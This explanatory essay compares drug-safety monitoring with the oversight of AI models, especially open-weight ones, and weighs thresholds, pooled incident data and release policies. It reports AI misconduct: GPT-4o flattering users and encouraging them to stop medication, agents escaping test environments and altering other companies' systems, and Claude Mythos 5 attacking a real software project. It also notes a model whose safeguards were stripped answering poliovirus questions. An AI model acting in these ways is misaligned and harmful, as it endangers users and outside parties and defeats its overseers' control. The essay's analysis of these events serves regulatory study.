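In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering and agreeable. Dai and colleagues recount that users posted examples online in which it supported conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the update about a week after releasing it, without waiting for proof of harm. Users found the problem quickly because it was widespread and the examples were easy to share. A private conversation that slowly reinforces one person's delusion is much less likely to spread widely online.

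When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, including some who were emotionally attached to the older model, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. In September the company introduced parental controls and began sending some sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before answering.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, six months after the Raine lawsuit, but left the model available to software developers at the time. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models had improved. It did not call this a safety withdrawal. As with drugs withdrawn for "commercial reasons", outsiders cannot tell how much the suspected harm contributed to the decision.

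### The European Commission's inquiries

Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026). Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

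The AI Office's enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. For general-purpose models, the office can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission may first have to establish that the AI Act covers these incidents. Some lawyers argue that it does not, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. But the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which arguably includes a test in which an agent breaks into another organisation's computers. The code of practice calls for signatories to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, with a five-day deadline for cyberattacks. If the exemption applies, though, the Act itself would not require a developer to report an attack by an unreleased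 model, even one on an outside company.

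## What drug safety offers the monitoring of AI models, and where the comparison fails

Incident-reporting laws cover only the start of the process that drug regulators follow from a first report to a restriction. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on communications policy, made the American proposal that comes closest to the whole process. It concerns open-weight models, whose numerical parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

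### The NTIA proposal and what became of it

In its *Recommendations*, NTIA asks the government to collect evidence on the risks and benefits of open-weight models, compare it with thresholds, and consider restrictions if the added risks substantially outweigh the added benefits. For each risk, officials would choose warning indicators, a threshold for each indicator and a list of possible responses. For attacks on hospital computers, for example, one indicator could be the share of realistic hacking tasks that the best models complete. In 2024, NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions, but it did not rule them out for later models.

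The best closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, usually gain an ability before open ones do. NTIA therefore wanted officials to treat closed models as an early warning, and called the time before open models catch up the "policymaking runway". In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute put this gap at 4 to 7 months for hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

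The US government now does some of the testing that NTIA wanted, but it tests open models only after their release. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) finished assessing it on 8 July.

In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing AI models before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a summary of American press reports, says it covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, though officials might review open-weight models later if their abilities increase sharply. This exempts the models whose release nobody can undo. The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not tell whether it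 contained thresholds like NTIA's.

### Algorithmovigilance

Medical researchers have adapted drug monitoring to AI more directly. In 2021 Peter Embí, a specialist in medical computing, coined the word "algorithmovigilance" for detecting, understanding and preventing harm from algorithms in health care. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, take five practices from drug safety and propose a version of each for medical AI:

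| Practice | For drugs | For medical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation after approval | Studies of ordinary patients and periodic safety reports | Tests on data from other hospitals and later dates, and studies of how the system affects staff and patients |
| Case reports | Details of the patient, drug and reaction | Also the software version, the equipment and the events leading up to the error |
| Standard terms | A shared dictionary of reactions | Shared descriptions of data and models |
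| Judging the cause | Stopping and restarting the drug | Reproducing the error, then removing parts of the system one at a time |
| Informing users | Leaflets that list side effects by frequency | Documents that list known errors and the patient groups on which nobody has tested the system |

This works well for a hospital tool with one task. Suppose a program that reads scans begins to miss tumours after the hospital buys a new scanner. The hospital knows how many scans the program has read, and can run the same images through it again with different settings. Doctors can rarely repeat a harmful drug reaction as safely. Balendran and colleagues think their ideas also apply outside health care, but a general chatbot has no single task to count errors against.

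### Thresholds and deadlines

Merck and the FDA had not agreed in advance how large an excess of heart attacks would require a warning, and they took two years after the VIGOR trial to change the Vioxx label. An AI developer could commit before release to act when harm reaches a set level. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* (2026) recommends a monitoring plan with alert thresholds, named people responsible, and criteria for reverting to an older version or retiring the system.

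Thresholds go out of date. An American executive order of 2023 counted a model as potentially dangerous only if it had tens of billions of parameters. NTIA points out that the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 soon beat the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on several tests. A threshold based on what a model can do should last longer but, like a narrow list of reportable incidents, would miss unforeseen harms. Crossing a threshold should therefore force a review, but reviews should also be able to start in other ways.

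Merck also attributed the VIGOR result to naproxen and never ran a trial that could have tested that explanation. AI developers can test some explanations much faster than drug companies can. In a British government test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The model may have innocently thought the target was part of the exercise. The UK AI Security Institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, but the attack rate did not fall (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, October 2026). A regulator could reasonably demand a test like this within weeks.

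A deadline could not force a quick answer about chatbots and suicide, because a trial would have to follow hundreds of thousands of people for a year. A deadline is therefore useful only if the rules also specify what happens when it passes without an answer. While there was no answer about Vioxx, its sales continued by default.

### Pooling and sharing the evidence

Jüni and colleagues pooled trials of Vioxx in the order they finished and found that those completed by the end of 2000 showed about twice the risk of heart attack. AI regulators could pool incidents across companies in the same way. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes several incidents from this year. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test because an outside firm had set up the test wrongly, and it then altered another company's systems.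 Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also escaped its test environment but did not enter anyone else's systems. A company can attribute one such case to a faulty setup, but similar cases at several companies suggest that agents often exploit faulty setups.

But a pooled count of escapes is hard to interpret without the number of tests. Four escapes in 200 tests would be alarming, while four in two million might not be. The models also differ, so a pooled rate could combine a model that is still dangerous with others that their developers have fixed. Statistical methods can limit the false alarms that come from checking the data repeatedly, as they do in vaccine monitoring, but they cannot solve either of these problems.

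Outsiders need access to the evidence as well. Nissen and Wolski could warn about rosiglitazone because GSK's public register included 26 trials that no journal had published. For AI, the equivalent would be test results, incident records and, with safeguards, records of conversations. As an example of missing evidence, Gailmard and colleagues note that Anthropic had not published the internal studies behind its chief executive's warning that AI could help people make biological weapons.

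Publishing everything would be reckless, because conversations are private and a detailed test report could help an attacker. Balendran and colleagues suggest limiting access to approved analysts or using artificial data that imitates real records. But such protections can damage the evidence. Steps to hide patients' identities may be one reason Wallach and colleagues undercounted deaths in the rosiglitazone trials. Open-weight models have an advantage because any researcher can examine them, though not how other people use them.

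### Who decides, and what they can order

David Graham told the Senate that the FDA office that approved Vioxx was the greatest obstacle to acting on its harms. AI companies have the same conflict of interest when they release a model and then judge its incidents themselves. If government staff begin clearing models for release, other staff should investigate the harms that follow.

The objection is that few people have the necessary skills, so dividing a small staff could leave both halves too weak. According to Gailmard and colleagues, the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) had a budget of $10 million in fiscal 2024, while Amazon alone had invested $4 billion in Anthropic. The EU's compromise for drugs is a separate safety committee made up largely of people from the approving agencies, and this arrangement would be easier to copy.

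The bowel drug alosetron was withdrawn, then returned for severely ill patients. Tighter restrictions might have avoided the withdrawal. A company that hosts an AI model has even more options short of withdrawal. It can remove one feature, exclude children, or limit risky abilities to customers whose identity it has checked. NTIA's options for governments range from banning all public access to allowing online use while keeping the model's weights private.

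A partial restriction can become a total one. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both off worldwide. They stayed off for 18 days, according to the R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. Restrictions can also fail because people ignore them, as hospitals did with hydroxyethyl starch.

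### Why FDA-style approval fits AI poorly

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine whether the government could license advanced AI as it licenses drugs. They define approval regulation as a system in which a product needs a government licence that depends on required experiments, and they identify several ways in which it fits AI badly. The product is hard to define because developers keep changing it and others build on it. Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to some of the possible harms. Those harms may spread beyond the people who use the model, and responsibility is divided among many companies.

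Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, and they expect better tests and experience with milder rules to help. But their objections also apply to monitoring after release. The FDA judges each compound at a particular dose for a particular disease. A general-purpose model has no dose or approved use, so there is no obvious benefit-risk balance to revise when someone reports harm.

### Downloaded weights cannot be recalled

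When a company withdraws a drug, it stops making the pills and the remaining supply runs out. Model weights, however, are not used up, and copying them costs almost nothing. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the developer has no "kill switch". Anthropic could turn off its hosted models within hours of an order, but Z.ai could not have done the same with GLM-5.2 once people had downloaded it.

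Monitoring serves a different purpose for open-weight models than for drugs. Drug withdrawals have often taken years, but they still protected patients who had not yet taken the drug. The 22 days CAISI needed to assess the open-weight model GLM-5.2 were enough for copies to spread around the world. Evidence about a released model can still help people strengthen their defences and inform decisions about the next model. But to prevent the release of a dangerous ability, officials would have to act on evidence from closed models before open-weight models gain it.

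### Uncounted users and altered models

Drug regulators can estimate exposure from sales, but nobody keeps a comparable count for open-weight models. Download counts don't show how much a model is used, since a company may download it once and serve a million customers, while a hobbyist may download it five times and never use it. Disproportionality screening doesn't require the number of users, but each report must name the right product, and people often don't know which model is behind the service they use.

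Faults are harder to trace when a model has been altered. According to Lawfare, Rio de Janeiro's city government released its own open model in June 2026, built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. If a service that used Rio's model gave someone dangerous advice, investigators would have to find out whether the fault lay in Qwen, the city's changes or the service. Gailmard and colleagues note that people who adapt a model can weaken its safeguards without meaning to.

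Others remove the safeguards deliberately, sometimes in minutes. MacCarthy describes an experiment by Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, although this does not show that its instructions would have worked. A test of the original version would have missed the problem, so testers should also examine open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

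Deliberate harm also makes the statistics less reliable. People misuse drugs too, but they mostly injure themselves, and doctors see the results. Attackers who use a model against others have reason to hide it. They also change their methods when the old ones stop working, so the rate of past attacks is a poorer guide to the future than a drug's past rate of liver failure.

### Rare catastrophes and short-lived models

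Drug monitoring depends on a series of cases. Regulators can compare a tenth case of liver failure with the first nine, but the first AI-assisted pandemic would already be a catastrophe. A short period without catastrophes also provides little reassurance. If a type of model has been public for two years without one, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/2, or 1.5 catastrophes a year. The true rate is probably much lower, but two years is too short a period to show that.

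Regulators must therefore rely on warning signs such as hacking scores, escapes from test environments and failed attacks. Like blood sugar in the rosiglitazone case, these may not predict the outcome that matters. A laboratory test might overstate how useful a model is to a real attacker, or understate how dangerous it could become when combined with other tools.

AI models also change faster than committees make decisions. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model. By mid-August, Kimi K3 was available and did better than GLM-5.2 in CAISI's tests, and by late September Z.ai had released GLM-5.3. Even the EU's drug safety committee, which is not slow for a drug regulator, has typically taken five months to assess a signal.

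Rapid replacement of hosted models is partly an advantage, because a developer can correct a fault for everyone at once, whereas a drug company cannot repair a molecule. But the new version may have new faults, and evidence about the old one may no longer apply. With open weights, anyone who prefers the old version can keep using it.

### Restrict on evidence

NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* compared three policies: restricting open weights, monitoring them while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. It recommended monitoring, partly because a ban would have prevented researchers from learning about the risks and benefits. The withdrawal of the drug Bendectin supports this choice, because it deprived millions of women of a useful medicine without protecting anyone.

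The best reply is that evidence about an open model arrives too late, and that the government may not be ready to act on it. NTIA itself wrote in 2024 that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond effectively. With four to seven months to act, officials would need to have their tests, thresholds and legal powers in place before a closed model gained a dangerous ability.

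They would also have to restrict an open model because of what a different model had done. Drug safety has a precedent for this, because the case for withdrawing benfluorex in 1999 rested largely on the harm from a chemically related drug. The argument is weaker for AI, because two models with similar scores may behave differently.

### Withhold until safety is shown

One argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that nobody can reverse a release, whereas a delayed release can still go ahead later. This permanence increases the loss from wrongly releasing a model, so a comparison of expected losses justifies waiting at a lower probability of harm. Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide, before anyone knew about the birth defects, shows what such a rule can prevent. *Certified Safe* (2024) recommends seriously considering an approval system for the most advanced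 AI, but only after the government has built the means to run one.

MacCarthy's version is less strict. He would require every model, open or closed, to pass a risk assessment before entering the American market, and would ban those that fail. He answers the objection that criminals would still get banned models by arguing that the United States could enforce the ban against websites that distribute weights and cloud companies that run them, and could seek China's cooperation on the rest. Such a ban would deter casual users and most businesses, but it would do less to stop an attacker who already has a copy and the hardware to run it. Some models are small enough to run on a personal computer.

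If "safe" means that no altered version of a model could ever cause serious harm, no test can show that a model is safe, and requiring proof of safety becomes a permanent ban. An approval system would need a defined set of tests and a limit on acceptable risk. In the United States, it might also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way.

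### Release openly unless harm is proved

Open weights have large, immediate benefits. Companies can adapt a model to their own work, keep confidential data on their own computers and often pay less. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that a mix of open and closed models also helps defensive tools spread. The R Street Institute adds that when the United States makes its models harder to use, customers turn to Chinese ones. On this view, the 18 days without Anthropic's two models certainly did damage and may not have improved security.

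The case is strongest when an equally capable model is already available for download, because withholding another one then protects hardly anyone. It is much weaker for the first open model with a dangerous new ability. Proof of harm from that model would come only after someone had used it to do harm, and by then the downloaded copies could not be recalled. Merck showed how long a manufacturer can dispute the evidence while its product stays on sale.

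Hedlin wants the United States to lead in open-weight models while making them safer. The government would promise to buy models that met standards of performance and safety, paying only on delivery. Hedlin thinks this would cost tens of billions of dollars. Hedlin also hopes American researchers can find better ways to remove dangerous abilities before release and to build safeguards that users cannot easily remove. Independent testers would have to check whether those methods work by trying to restore the abilities and break the safeguards while the developer could still withhold the weights.
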